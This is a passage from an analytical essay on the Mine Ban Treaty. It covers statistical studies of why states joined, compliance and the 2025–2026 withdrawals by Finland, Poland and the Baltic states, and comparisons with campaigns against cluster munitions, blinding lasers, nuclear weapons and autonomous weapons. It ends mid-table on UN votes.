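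Raising e to the power of an estimate gives the factor by which the odds change. For a very poor country, each extra percentage point of GDP spent on the military cut the odds of signing by about a quarter, and a thousand kilometres of hostile border cut them by nearly three quarters. The military spending effect stops being statistically significant at incomes of about $10,000 per head, and the border effect at about $6,700. The state-interest account predicts this pattern, and Bae avoids the circular reasoning that weakens that account elsewhere, because none of these measures depends on whether a state signed.

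Having a powerful ally had the largest effect in the table, multiplying a state's odds of signing by about 19. In Bae's worked example, an otherwise average state has a 60% chance of signing without such an ally. The estimate in the table implies that an ally raises this to 97%, but Bae mistakenly gives 80%. Bae attributes the effect to deterrence, since a state with a strong protector has less need for mines. Groves and Bromund said the same of countries that relied on the United States.

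Region is another possible explanation. Most NATO members have a major power as an ally, and so do most Latin American states, through a defence pact with the United States. By Rutherford's figures, nearly every state in the Americas had signed. Having such an ally may therefore be a proxy for belonging to a region with particular neighbours, campaigners and summits. Bae didn't include region in the model, so the effects of ally and region can't be separated.

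Bae concludes that human rights were neither necessary nor sufficient for signing, but Bae's estimates don't justify playing down their role. The estimates imply that for an average state without a powerful ally, moving from the lowest civil liberties score to the highest raised the chance of signing from 43% to 73%. That would be a big effect, but it is too uncertain to be statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a modest negative effect to an enormous positive one.

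The result for unstable regimes also went against Bae's expectation that they would keep mines as a cheap way to hold territory against rebels. Among countries with less than $12,300 per head, those that signed averaged 12 years since their last change of regime, and those that didn't averaged 21 or 22. The difference isn't significant once the other factors are in the model. Still, it fits Price's point that insecure states such as Angola and Cambodia committed to the ban. Bae suggests that such governments had seen what mines did to their own people.

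The thesis has some technical weaknesses. Complete data existed for only 145 countries, and software estimated the missing figures for the other 48, which were probably among the poorest or most secretive. Only 58 states had not signed, which is few for a model that estimates 13 effects. Bae's significance test also counts only effects in the predicted direction, which makes it easier to pass. Under the usual two-sided test, the results for military spending, borders and allies remain significant, but a finding that troops abroad discouraged middle-income countries from signing does not.

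The main limitation of Bae's model for explaining how the ban spread is that it doesn't measure what other states were doing. It compares all 193 states at a single date, so it can't show whether any of them followed the others. The effects of threat aren't evidence against a cascade, since a hostile neighbour raises a state's threshold for joining.

### Following states over time

Later researchers have mostly used survival analysis, which estimates what raises the chance that a state still outside a treaty will ratify it in the coming year. Because the method follows each state year by year, it can account for how many of a state's neighbours had already joined.

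Karlas (2023), in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cooperation and Conflict*, applied the method to the CCW, the Mine Ban Treaty and the treaty on cluster munitions. Karlas accepts that campaigners and like-minded governments explain why these treaties exist, but argues that global socialization can't satisfactorily explain who ratified them. Every state was exposed to the same worldwide pressure, so that pressure can't account for the differences between them. In Karlas's account, being a democracy and having a high rate of ratification in its region encourage a state to ratify, while an insecure environment stops or delays ratification. The strength of these effects depends on how much security states give up by joining the particular treaty.

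The logic is sound, but it weakens the norm cascade explanation less than it seems to. Even in the threshold model, states under the same pressure can decide differently, because they stand to gain and lose different things. The pressure also varied between countries, since some national campaigns were much stronger than others.

The regional rate is a measure of peer influence. If Karlas is right about it, governments follow others, but mainly those nearby. The ban could then have spread through the Americas while stalling in the Middle East, where many nearby governments also stayed out. One or two neighbours joining would matter more to a hold-out than many distant members.

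A second study, Karlas's conference paper *Multilateral arms control*, covers 205 states and eight worldwide treaties from 1963 to 2018. It found that states are more likely to ratify when other members of their political and institutional networks do.

Two other studies examine different causes. In *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, Onderco and Vignoli (2025) studied how a treaty's wording and a state's security affect how long the state takes to ratify. Wallace used the Geneva Conventions and their two 1977 protocols to study whether states that had been through a war were more supportive of the laws of war afterwards.

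| Study | What it covers | Effect of threat or war | Peer influence among the main factors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bae | Signing the Mine Ban Treaty | Lowers the odds, mainly in poorer states | No |
| Karlas, 2023 article | Ratifying three treaties on conventional weapons | Prevents or delays ratification | Yes, by region |
| Karlas, conference paper | Ratifying eight arms control treaties | Changes how strongly peers and democracy matter | Yes, by network |
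| Onderco and Vignoli | Ratifying disarmament treaties, 1976–2020 | Rivalries slow ratification | No |
| Wallace | Ratifying the Geneva Conventions and protocols | Past wars make states less willing | No |

Threat matters in all five studies, even though they cover different treaties and measure it in different ways, which makes it the firmest statistical result about who joins. Wallace found that states that had suffered a war were less willing to accept rules, whether they had won or lost, and suggests that governments want to avoid constraints in the next war. This is perhaps the most surprising version of the result, because people who have suffered a war might be expected to want more rules. Landmines may be a partial exception, because badly mined countries could hope for help with clearance, which the Geneva Conventions didn't offer.

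The studies agree less about allies. Bae found a very large effect, while Onderco and Vignoli found only weak evidence that alliances speed up ratification. Onderco and Vignoli's study covers many treaties over more than forty years, so Bae's result may well partly reflect the Americas and NATO. Onderco and Vignoli also found that states are slower to join treaties with strict obligations but faster to join precise ones. The Mine Ban Treaty is both strict and precise, since it allows no reservations and leaves little doubt about what it forbids. Finnemore and Sikkink had likewise expected clear rules to spread more easily.

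More data won't fix one weakness in the evidence on peers, which is that states in the same region or network have a lot in common besides watching each other. They tend to face the same enemies, get richer at about the same time, belong to the same organizations and receive visits from the same campaigners. If Peru and Chile ratify within a year of each other, one may have followed the other, or both may have responded to something else. Econometricians call this the reflection problem, because an observer can't easily tell whether a person is moving their mirror image or the image is moving the person. Controlling for threat and democracy helps, but only with the shared causes that researchers have measured.

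Signature dates are especially unhelpful for studying the order in which states joined, because 122 governments signed in Ottawa within two days. Ratification dates are more spread out, but they depend heavily on how fast each country's parliament works.

Elections offer one way to test whether governments influenced each other or responded to a shared cause. Britain and France both changed their landmine policies in 1997 after elections that voters decided mostly on other issues, so the timing had little to do with landmine developments elsewhere. A researcher could check whether governments with close ties to either country then changed their own policies sooner than similar governments without such ties. If they did, a shared cause would be a much less likely explanation.

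Even a convincing result of that kind would concern only the decision to join. In a study of the time to ratification, a state leaves the analysis in the year it ratifies. The estimates therefore don't reflect what the state does later if a neighbour becomes dangerous and the state's reasons for joining disappear.

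## What states did after the treaty, in peace and under threat

A government that signed the treaty to win praise, or because its neighbours had signed, could still keep its mines or start using them again. Members' behaviour after 1997 is therefore a better test of whether the norm took hold than the number of signatures. For most of that time, complying was easy because few members feared an invasion. It became much harder for members near Russia after the full-scale attack on Ukraine in February 2022.

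### Keeping the promises in peacetime

Members have done best at destroying their stockpiles. By late 2025, 94 of them had finished, destroying more than 55 million mines in all, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual survey by the ICBL and its sister campaign on cluster munitions. Finland destroyed the last of its million mines in 2015, and Poland finished destroying more than a million in 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). The exceptions are Greece and Ukraine, which missed their deadlines in 2008 and 2010 respectively and still have stockpiled mines.

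Destroying a million mines is harder to reverse than signing a treaty, so it is better evidence of commitment. But armies also get rid of old ammunition they no longer want, and the totals don't show how many of the 55 million destroyed mines they would otherwise have kept.

Progress on the slower tasks has been patchier. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield, most recently Croatia in March 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In 2025, though, 26 members still had not finished clearance after working on it for twenty years or more. More than fifty members had not passed the laws they need to punish violations. Finland and Bangladesh each kept over 12,000 mines for training, although the treaty allows only the minimum necessary. Most of these shortfalls seem to come from a lack of money and attention rather than a plan to use mines again.

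The trade in antipersonnel mines had begun to shrink before the treaty existed. The United States stopped its exports in 1992 and other sellers followed, so the treaty accounts for only part of the decline. Production also fell. More than fifty countries once made the mines. In 2025 ICBL-CMC listed twelve countries that still made them or had not ruled it out, none of which had joined the treaty. Of these, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing them.

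### Hold-outs that adjusted without joining

The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty can change what powerful states do even if they refuse to join it. Once most governments treat a weapon as illegitimate, a hold-out that uses it has to explain itself to allies, voters and international organizations. The prospect of having to do so affects which weapons it buys, sells and uses. If Bower is right, the sceptics were wrong to say that the American, Russian and Chinese refusals of 1997 made the ban pointless.

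UN votes give his argument some support. Every year the General Assembly passes a resolution urging all states to join the treaty. In 1997 it passed by 142 votes to none, with 18 abstentions. In December 2024 it passed by 173 votes to one, with 14 abstentions and only Russia against. At least nine of the states that voted in favour were not parties to the treaty.

The hold-outs also explain why they haven't joined, much as Bower would expect. In 2024 Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea all said that they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but couldn't join because of their particular security needs. None of them defended the weapon itself. Singapore voted for the resolution while insisting on its right to acquire arms for self-defence, so its yes vote looks more like a substitute for joining than a step towards it. ICBL-CMC counts more than a dozen other governments,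 among them Finland and Estonia, that voted in favour for several years and then acceded.

States can vote without changing what they do, however, and their behaviour is less encouraging. Myanmar's armed forces have laid mines every year since the ICBL's first survey in 1999. Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine. Bower's argument works best for hold-outs that disliked criticism and had no pressing use for mines, so it is hard to tell whether fear of criticism or lack of need restrained them.

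### American policy since 1997

In 1998 President Clinton said the United States would join the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon found suitable alternatives to its mines. George W. Bush dropped that aim in 2004, but promised that American forces would stop using long-lived mines after 2010. Barack Obama limited the use of all antipersonnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014. Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in June 2022.

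American conduct varied much less than these announcements did. From 1997 to 2024 the United States used antipersonnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002 (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). It made and sold none, and paid more than any other country for mine clearance.

American forces used mines against Iraq in 1991, but in 2003 they invaded the country without using antipersonnel mines. They were mostly attacking in both wars, so a change in military need explains less of the difference than it might elsewhere, although commanders may have learned from 1991 that mines did little for them. In 2003 they were fighting beside British and Australian troops, whose governments had joined the treaty, which barred them from helping anyone else use antipersonnel mines. If that influenced American planners, the treaty constrained the United States through its allies.

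The United States relaxed this restraint when a partner was losing ground. In 2022 the Biden administration had promised not to export antipersonnel mines. On 20 November 2024 it announced that it would send some to Ukraine, and on 2 December it announced a second transfer. It called the transfers a limited exception.

A year later, on 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the 2022 policy. His memo removed the geographic limits and let field commanders decide when to use mines, provided the mines are "non-persistent", meaning they stop working after a set time. The treaty bans those too. American policy is now roughly where it was in 2020. Every change of party in the White House since 2014 has reversed the policy, so the norm was evidently never firmly established in Washington, even when American soldiers were following most of it.

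### Members at war

The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor found new use of antipersonnel mines by five governments: Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. Of these, only Ukraine is a member of the treaty. It also found that armed groups had laid mines in Colombia, India, Pakistan and nine African countries, as ABC News reports.

Ten of those twelve countries belong to the treaty. Their governments, including those of Colombia, Mali and Nigeria, were fighting groups that laid mines, yet the survey does not list any of them as laying mines in return. That is better evidence for the norm than anything members did in peacetime. But an army hunting small bands of rebels has less use for mines than outnumbered infantry holding a line, and researchers in the Sahel often can't get close enough to check whether armies are laying mines.

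In July and August 2025, during a border dispute between Thailand and Cambodia, both members of the treaty, several Thai soldiers lost limbs to mines while on patrol. Thailand accused Cambodian forces of recently laying the mines, and Cambodia said they were left over from earlier wars. A British mine expert who had worked in Cambodia judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. The 2026 survey reported evidence of mine use on the border but did not establish who was responsible.

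If the Thai account is right, Cambodia broke the treaty less than a year after hosting its review conference, despite having one of the world's largest populations of mine survivors. But Cambodia denied laying mines rather than claiming a right to lay them. Thailand didn't threaten to leave the treaty. It asked for an explanation through the UN secretary-general, as the treaty provides, and Cambodia answered in October.

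Casualty figures are a poor measure of whether members obey the treaty. MAG notes that the 2025 total was 10% higher than the year before and the highest since 2020, but much of the increase came from old minefields in Syria. Myanmar, which never joined, had the most victims for the third year running, with 1,891. More troubling for the ban itself, factory-made antipersonnel mines killed or injured 1,540 people in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. Members also cleared 18% less land in 2025 than in 2024, about 388 square kilometres, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian report on the survey.

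### The five withdrawals

No state had left the treaty before 2025. On 18 March that year, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". They promised to keep to the laws of war, including the protection of civilians (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). On 1 April, Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, announced that his government would prepare to leave too. He said that Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted more freedom to prepare in case the threat grew.

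All five parliaments voted by large majorities to leave the treaty, including 157 to 18 in Finland. Human Rights Watch calls the procedures formal but rushed.

| Left the treaty on | States | Had given notice on |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2025 | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 |
| 10 January 2026 | Finland | 10 July 2025 |
| 20 February 2026 | Poland | 20 August 2025 |

The state-interest account predicts that members will leave when they feel threatened, but it needs to explain why the armies of three of these countries had recently said they could manage without mines. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in June 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine had begun, that they did not see the mines as a critical capability. In January 2024 the Latvian armed forces advised against withdrawal after an assessment, and their commander said that more modern weapons worked better. In December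 2024 the Estonian commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that Estonia could defend itself without leaving the treaty. Three months later, the Estonian defence minister recommended leaving.

For Finland, the most detailed answer comes from *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From expendable to indispensable"), Anna Savolainen's November 2026 study for the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI). She cites political shifts in the United States and Finland, Finland's demographic and economic situation, and, above all, a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. Russian forces there have often attacked on foot, and mines help most against that kind of attack. So what Finland would lose by giving up mines, the c in the earlier formula, seems to have grown because its planners changed their minds about what a Russian attack would look like.

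That explanation fits Estonia less well. By December 2024 General Merilo had nearly three years of the war to learn from, and he still saw no need to withdraw. Little about Russian infantry tactics can have changed by March, but American policy had changed. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his administration began to suggest that it might attach conditions to defending NATO allies. In Bae's figures, having a powerful ally was the strongest predictor of signing the treaty, so doubts about the ally could plausibly make a member want to leave. Politicians in the four neighbouring countries may also simply have wanted to act together, and the generals may have gone along with them.

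Campaigners tried hard to stop the five governments from withdrawing, but none changed its decision. The ICBL collected more than 80,000 signatures across Europe, and 101 Nobel laureates, including former Polish president Lech Wałęsa, warned against withdrawal. Lloyd Axworthy signed an appeal. The UN secretary-general said he was "gravely concerned", and at least 22 treaty members and a group of African states objected.

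ICBL-CMC describes the other members' public reaction to the withdrawals as "relatively muted". At their annual meeting in December 2025, some delegations said they understood the leavers' security concerns, and the final report expressed "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. The cascade explanation relies on governments disliking criticism from their peers, and here the criticism was mild. A stronger reaction might have worked better, but it's doubtful that any statement in Geneva would have outweighed fear of a Russian invasion.

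A more practical problem may be working with neighbouring forces. Sweden interprets the treaty strictly, and FOI expects this to complicate Sweden's close military cooperation with Finland. NATO members that belong to the treaty will have to work out what their forces may do alongside an ally that lays mines.

The states that left the treaty now plan to make or buy mines. Lithuania plans to make them. Poland wants nearly 15 million from its own manufacturers, according to figures from the clearance charity Norwegian People's Aid, cited by Teknisk Ukeblad. Finland plans to make a million from 2028, as many as it had destroyed by 2015. Campaigners were still fighting the Finnish and Polish purchases in October 2026, when they wrote to the UN secretary-general, the Red Cross, EU officials and foreign ministers (Perttula, 2026, *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat*).

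### Ukraine's claimed suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because it was at war. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced on 29 June 2025 that he had signed a decree proposing withdrawal, but withdrawing would have freed Ukraine to use mines only after it stopped fighting. On 18 July, Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the end of the war.

Ukraine bases its legal argument on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. Ukraine says that it relied on this promise when it signed the mine ban, and that the Russian invasion destroyed the basis of its consent.

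Human Rights Watch and the ICBL reject this use of Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. They point out that the Mine Ban Treaty applies "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. Their strongest objection seems to be that the treaty's withdrawal clause deals expressly with members at war. Its drafters therefore foresaw that a member might be attacked and decided that it should stay bound, so a war is not the kind of unexpected change that Article 62 covers. The two groups also argue that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out using Article 62 during armed conflict. This objection is weaker, because Article 73 provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, which leaves the matter open.

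The other members sided with the critics. At their meeting in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend, they stated that the treaty does not allow suspension.

Ukraine's conduct changed before its legal position did. Human Rights Watch says that Ukrainian forces have used antipersonnel mines since 2022, though ICBL-CMC considers the scale unclear. In November 2024 Ukraine repeated its commitment to destroy its remaining 4.3 million Soviet-era mines, but it also received its first American mines that month. Its foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines gives the aggressor an unfair advantage, which is an understandable complaint because only Ukraine has signed the ban.

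Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch dismissed Ukraine's proposed withdrawal as a symbolic bid for "political cover". She may be right, but a government seeks political cover only when it expects criticism to harm it, and Ukraine depends on European governments that belong to the treaty. It drafted a legal case and a list of conditions for returning to the ban, when it could have quietly kept using mines.

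### Who stayed and who joined

In mid-2025 the treaty had 166 members, and eight of them shared a land border with Russia. Five of the eight left the treaty, and Ukraine claimed to suspend it. Only Norway and Belarus, a Russian ally, made no change. None of the other 158 members has left.

Exposure to Russia explains this pattern far better than worldwide imitation does. If governments elsewhere had been waiting for someone else to go first, the five exits gave them an excuse to leave, but so far none has. Even Thailand stayed in the treaty, despite a recent grievance and a hostile border.

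Imitation within the region is harder to rule out. Four of the five states jointly announced their recommendation to withdraw, and Finland followed two weeks later. But Finland had begun moving towards withdrawal before the other four. A group of Finnish lawmakers and former officials launched an initiative for it in November 2024, and the defence minister said in December that the government was considering it. The reflection problem applies here too, because these neighbours were watching the same war as well as each other.

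The withdrawals have weakened peer pressure much more in Europe than in the world as a whole. The share of states in the treaty fell by about two and a half percentage points worldwide. Among NATO's 32 members, the number in the treaty fell from 31 to 26, and among the EU's 27, it fell from 27 to 22. If governments mainly follow others in their region, as Karlas found, the next European government that feels threatened will find it easier to leave.

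Norway is the obvious country to compare with the five, because it borders Russia and belongs to NATO but has criticized the withdrawals. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued in April 2025 that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma on mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them. A government that values the norm for its own sake would argue this way. But Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, in the far north, while Finland's is over 1,300. Norway also hosted the talks that produced the treaty, and its government has worked closely with campaigners for decades. Norway therefore fits all three explanations, so its case alone can't distinguish between them.

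Three states have joined since the start of 2025. The first two, and the first new members since 2017, were the Marshall Islands, which ratified in March 2025, more than 27 years after signing, and Tonga, which acceded in June. Both have spoken of bringing in the rest of the Pacific, which may reflect some regional peer pressure, but neither had any military use for mines.

Lebanon joined the treaty in 2026, in the middle of an armed conflict, which a simple version of the state-interest account would not predict. But like Angola and Cambodia in the 1990s, Lebanon has suffered badly from mines on its own land, and it may expect help clearing them. After the five exits and Lebanon's accession, the treaty has 162 members.

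### Whether members internalized the norm

The five states that left the treaty behaved as if the norm still meant something to them. They gave notice, waited out the six months, sent ministers to explain the decision and promised to protect civilians. All five had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. Finnemore and Sikkink hold that a norm exists if those who break it feel they have to give reasons, and by that standard it still existed for these governments.

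The political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argued in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020) that disputes about whether a norm applies in a particular case can leave it intact or even strengthen it, while disputes about whether the norm is right at all tend to weaken it. The five governments cited their own exposed position and did not claim that mines were acceptable everywhere, which is closer to the first kind of dispute. But they left the treaty outright, and orders for millions of mines may do more to make the weapon seem normal again than careful wording does to prevent it.

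Leaving a treaty politely does not show that a state had internalized its norm, which would mean it had stopped asking whether to obey. The armies of Latvia and Estonia had concluded that their countries should stay in the treaty, but they based this on military advantages and disadvantages, and the policy changed when that assessment did. In October 2024 Finland joined the other Nordic countries in a statement reaffirming their commitment to the treaty. Its government announced less than six months later that it was preparing to leave, and most of its parliament agreed. If Finland had considered landmines taboo, it would probably not have changed its position that quickly.

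The norm still had some influence on these states. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 gave Finland and Poland reason to worry about their neighbour, but Finland went on destroying its mines until 2015 and Poland until 2016. They may have thought the mines useless or a full-scale war unlikely. But neither used the withdrawal clause for another nine years, and both went without a weapon they are now paying to replace.

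## Comparisons with campaigns against other weapons

The landmine ban had several advantages. Most armies could manage without landmines, the campaign was good, and the governments that wanted a ban had left the forum where others could block it. One case can't show which of these mattered most. Campaigners have since used much the same methods against other weapons, but the military value of the weapons and the forums for the talks have varied. Some of the campaigners are also the same. Mary Wareham, who accused Ukraine of seeking political cover, previously coordinated the campaign against autonomous weapons.

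The comparison is rough because there are few campaigns and the weapons differ in many ways. Later campaigners and the governments that opposed them had also studied the earlier campaigns.

### Cluster munitions

Cluster bomblets that fail to explode can kill people years later, so campaigners could reuse much of the case against mines. By Petrova's counts, support for a ban grew from 8 states in September 2006 to 94 signatories in December 2008. That is an average of 3.2 states a month, slightly faster than the 3.0 a month for landmines between August 1994 and December 1997.

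The diplomacy followed the same route. At the CCW's review conference in November 2006, only 25 states supported a declaration presented by Sweden, but Norway invited governments to Oslo to negotiate a ban outside the CCW. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) recall fears that too few would accept. But the supporters included several European middle powers, and others soon followed.

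Britain had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003 and at first opposed a ban. Petrova's *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016) traces how it came to champion the treaty instead. The government had offered to give up its "dumb" cluster munitions but keep the "smart" ones, including the M85, an artillery bomblet with a self-destruct device that was supposed to leave very few duds. Investigators then examined places in southern Lebanon where Israel had fired M85s in 2006 and found that about one in ten had failed to explode. Britain had defended the weapon as reliable, so it had no good answer. In May 2008, during the final negotiations in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave up the M85 as well.

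Petrova calls the first part of this entrapment, because the government had accepted a standard that its own weapon then failed to meet. Enticement is the attraction of being praised as a leader. The case fits poorly with the view that states give up only weapons they have stopped using, although the treaty did exempt some advanced munitions that carry a few large bomblets with their own sensors, which made the ban easier for rich armies to accept. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of this treaty too. Lithuania left it in March 2025, nine months before it left the Mine Ban Treaty.

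### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A laser can also disable a tank by destroying its optical sensors, and the same beam can permanently blind the crew. Sweden and Switzerland began seeking a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. The Red Cross took up the issue in 1989 and held four expert meetings over the next two years. It relied on medical and legal arguments and did not publicly shame governments.

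The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers, but then adopted a national policy of not using them and became one of the ban's main supporters. In October 1995 the CCW's members agreed on a protocol that bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. A few types had reached the battlefield by then, but no army had used them widely. Governments can therefore ban a weapon before it has harmed many people. It helped that everyone could imagine being blinded, even if they had never heard of the weapon.

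The ban also required armies to give up very little. Britain and the United States got the narrow wording they wanted, which covers only weapons designed to blind and excludes accidental injuries. Armies kept their range finders, guidance systems and lasers for destroying sensors.

The members agreed on this protocol at the same Vienna conference where they failed to agree on landmines, and both decisions required consensus. So a consensus rule can still produce a ban unless at least one member badly wants to keep the weapon, as several did with mines.

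### The nuclear weapons ban

In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, the same number that had signed the Mine Ban Treaty. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons had deliberately revived the humanitarian approach. According to Rosert and Sauer, it publicized research on what nuclear explosions do to people and built a coalition of NGOs, academics, retired statesmen and governments without nuclear weapons. The negotiators worked under the General Assembly, where no single state could veto the text.

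None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and neither has any NATO member. Nearly all the states that did join had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons, so they gave up almost nothing new. Supporters hope that stigma will eventually influence the others, as Bower argues the mine ban influenced American policy, but there is little sign of this so far.

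The two totals of 122 therefore aren't equivalent. The landmine total included France, Britain, Italy and South Africa, which had made the weapon. States can get a treaty written by leaving a consensus forum, but that doesn't get the states that rely on the weapon to join.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. That definition comes from American military doctrine, and the Red Cross and the campaigners later adopted it. Some of these weapons have existed for years. Rosert and Sauer cite the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it finds a target. Automatic missile defences are even older. Recent progress in AI makes autonomy possible in far more weapons.

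Academics were the first to warn about autonomous weapons, and a group of them formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. The issue gained political weight only after Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began the next year, and by May 2020 it had 160 member organizations in 66 countries, some of them led by veterans of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns. States have discussed the subject under the CCW since 2014, at first in informal meetings and since 2017 in a group of governmental experts.

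The campaigners modeled their approach closely on the landmine campaign. They asked for a ban, argued that the weapons couldn't distinguish civilians from soldiers, began in the CCW and considered leaving it when progress was slow. Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers to see whether this approach suited the new weapon. They looked at how campaigners presented the issue, which actors they mobilized and which institution they worked through. The table summarizes their findings.

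| | Blinding lasers | Antipersonnel landmines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue: the harm | Blindness, which everyone understands | Amputees, with photographs and hospital data | No typical injury and no typical image |
| Issue: the legal principle | Armies must not cause unnecessary suffering | Armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers | Humans must keep control, which isn't yet settled law |
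| Actors | Sweden, France and the Red Cross, with little public campaigning | ICBL, Red Cross and Canada | Large campaign and 30 states, but no leading government |
| Institution | CCW, by consensus | CCW at first, then talks with a two-thirds vote available | CCW, by consensus |

They found that the campaign's main problem was the issue itself. Apart from the missing leader, they found little wrong with its work on actors. It lobbied capitals, supplied expertise and won over the UN secretary-general, much as the ICBL had.

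### Autonomy is a function

Landmines come in many designs, but it is easy to tell whether an object is a landmine. Rosert and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons don't form a category in this way, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. The degree of autonomy can also change from one task to the next. A drone that picks its own targets may look exactly like one that a pilot steers remotely, and a software update might let the piloted drone pick its own targets too.

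Autonomous weapons are hard to stigmatize because people need a reasonably clear line between what is acceptable and what isn't, and the usual definition doesn't draw one. It covers missile defences that hardly anybody wants to ban, and arguably even landmines, which also attack without a human decision at the time. Press reports also blur the line between autonomous weapons and those that people control. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Lebanon and elsewhere, but people still steer a great many of the drones in those wars.

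Rosert and Sauer also doubt the legal argument. A landmine will never tell a child from a soldier, but software that recognizes targets is improving and might one day make fewer mistakes than a tired soldier. If a campaign's main objection is that the machines are indiscriminate, that objection could stop applying as the technology improves. The name "killer robots" gets attention, but it also suggests science fiction, which opponents used to argue that the discussion was premature.

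They recommended that campaigners make three changes. Campaigners should argue mainly that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, since no technical improvement can fix that. They should ask for a rule requiring human control over the use of force, instead of a ban on a type of weapon. And they should press the CCW to take majority votes, since its consensus rule is a custom that the convention doesn't require.

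Rosert and Sauer explain persuasively why the campaign was difficult, but they acknowledge that they can't rank the factors by importance. Both earlier campaigns in their comparison succeeded, so there is no failed campaign to check the explanation against. Their proposal for majority voting also has an obvious problem, since the states that benefit from the veto would presumably veto its removal.

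### How campaigners replied, and the case against stigma

Campaigners answer the charge that they are acting too early by pointing out that the laser ban was preventive, and that banning a weapon becomes much harder once armies have built their plans around it. The campaign also moved some way towards Rosert and Sauer's position, and by 2019 its outline of a treaty included a positive duty to keep meaningful human control.

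In 2021 the Red Cross proposed getting round the definition problem another way, by banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects a user can't predict, and restricting where, when and against which targets armies may use the rest. A missile defence system would remain legal under those restrictions. This avoids sorting machines into good and bad ones, but it gives up the simplicity that helped the landmine campaign. Campaigners could put "No mines" on a placard and inspectors could count mines, but neither approach works for a rule about how long a weapon may search an area, and for what.

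The campaigners disagree with Rosert and Sauer about where to negotiate. Human Rights Watch argued in 2022 that supporters should negotiate outside the CCW if necessary, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions.

Other scholars think stigmatization itself is the problem. In *When stigmatization does not work*, Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek dispute the assumption that a strong stigma is always the best way to get a weapon banned. They argue that because autonomous weapons are technically complex and there is little evidence of what they have done, the campaign against them used alarming language about a threat it couldn't define or document. The landmine campaign used equally strong language but could support it with the hospital records.

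Events since 2020 give some reason to doubt that the message was the main obstacle. By 2026 supporters of a treaty were asking for a mix of prohibitions and restrictions centred on human control, and were still working inside the CCW. They had adopted much of the advice, but the same few governments still blocked them.

### How many states support a treaty

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer counted 30 states in favour of a treaty on autonomous weapons, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Austria was the only member of the European Union among them. In November 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98, about half of all states, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

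The growth is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many governments outside the 30 belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, which had already said new international law was needed. A "legally binding instrument" can also be much weaker than the ban that campaigners originally wanted.

UN votes give a higher total. Resolutions go first to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, and a few weeks later to the full Assembly. Stop Killer Robots reported the committee's recent votes in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, which covers the October 2026 vote. For the full Assembly, the 2023 figure comes from a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons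 Resolution at the UNGA*; the 2024 figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024); and the 2025 figures come from the official record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 for |
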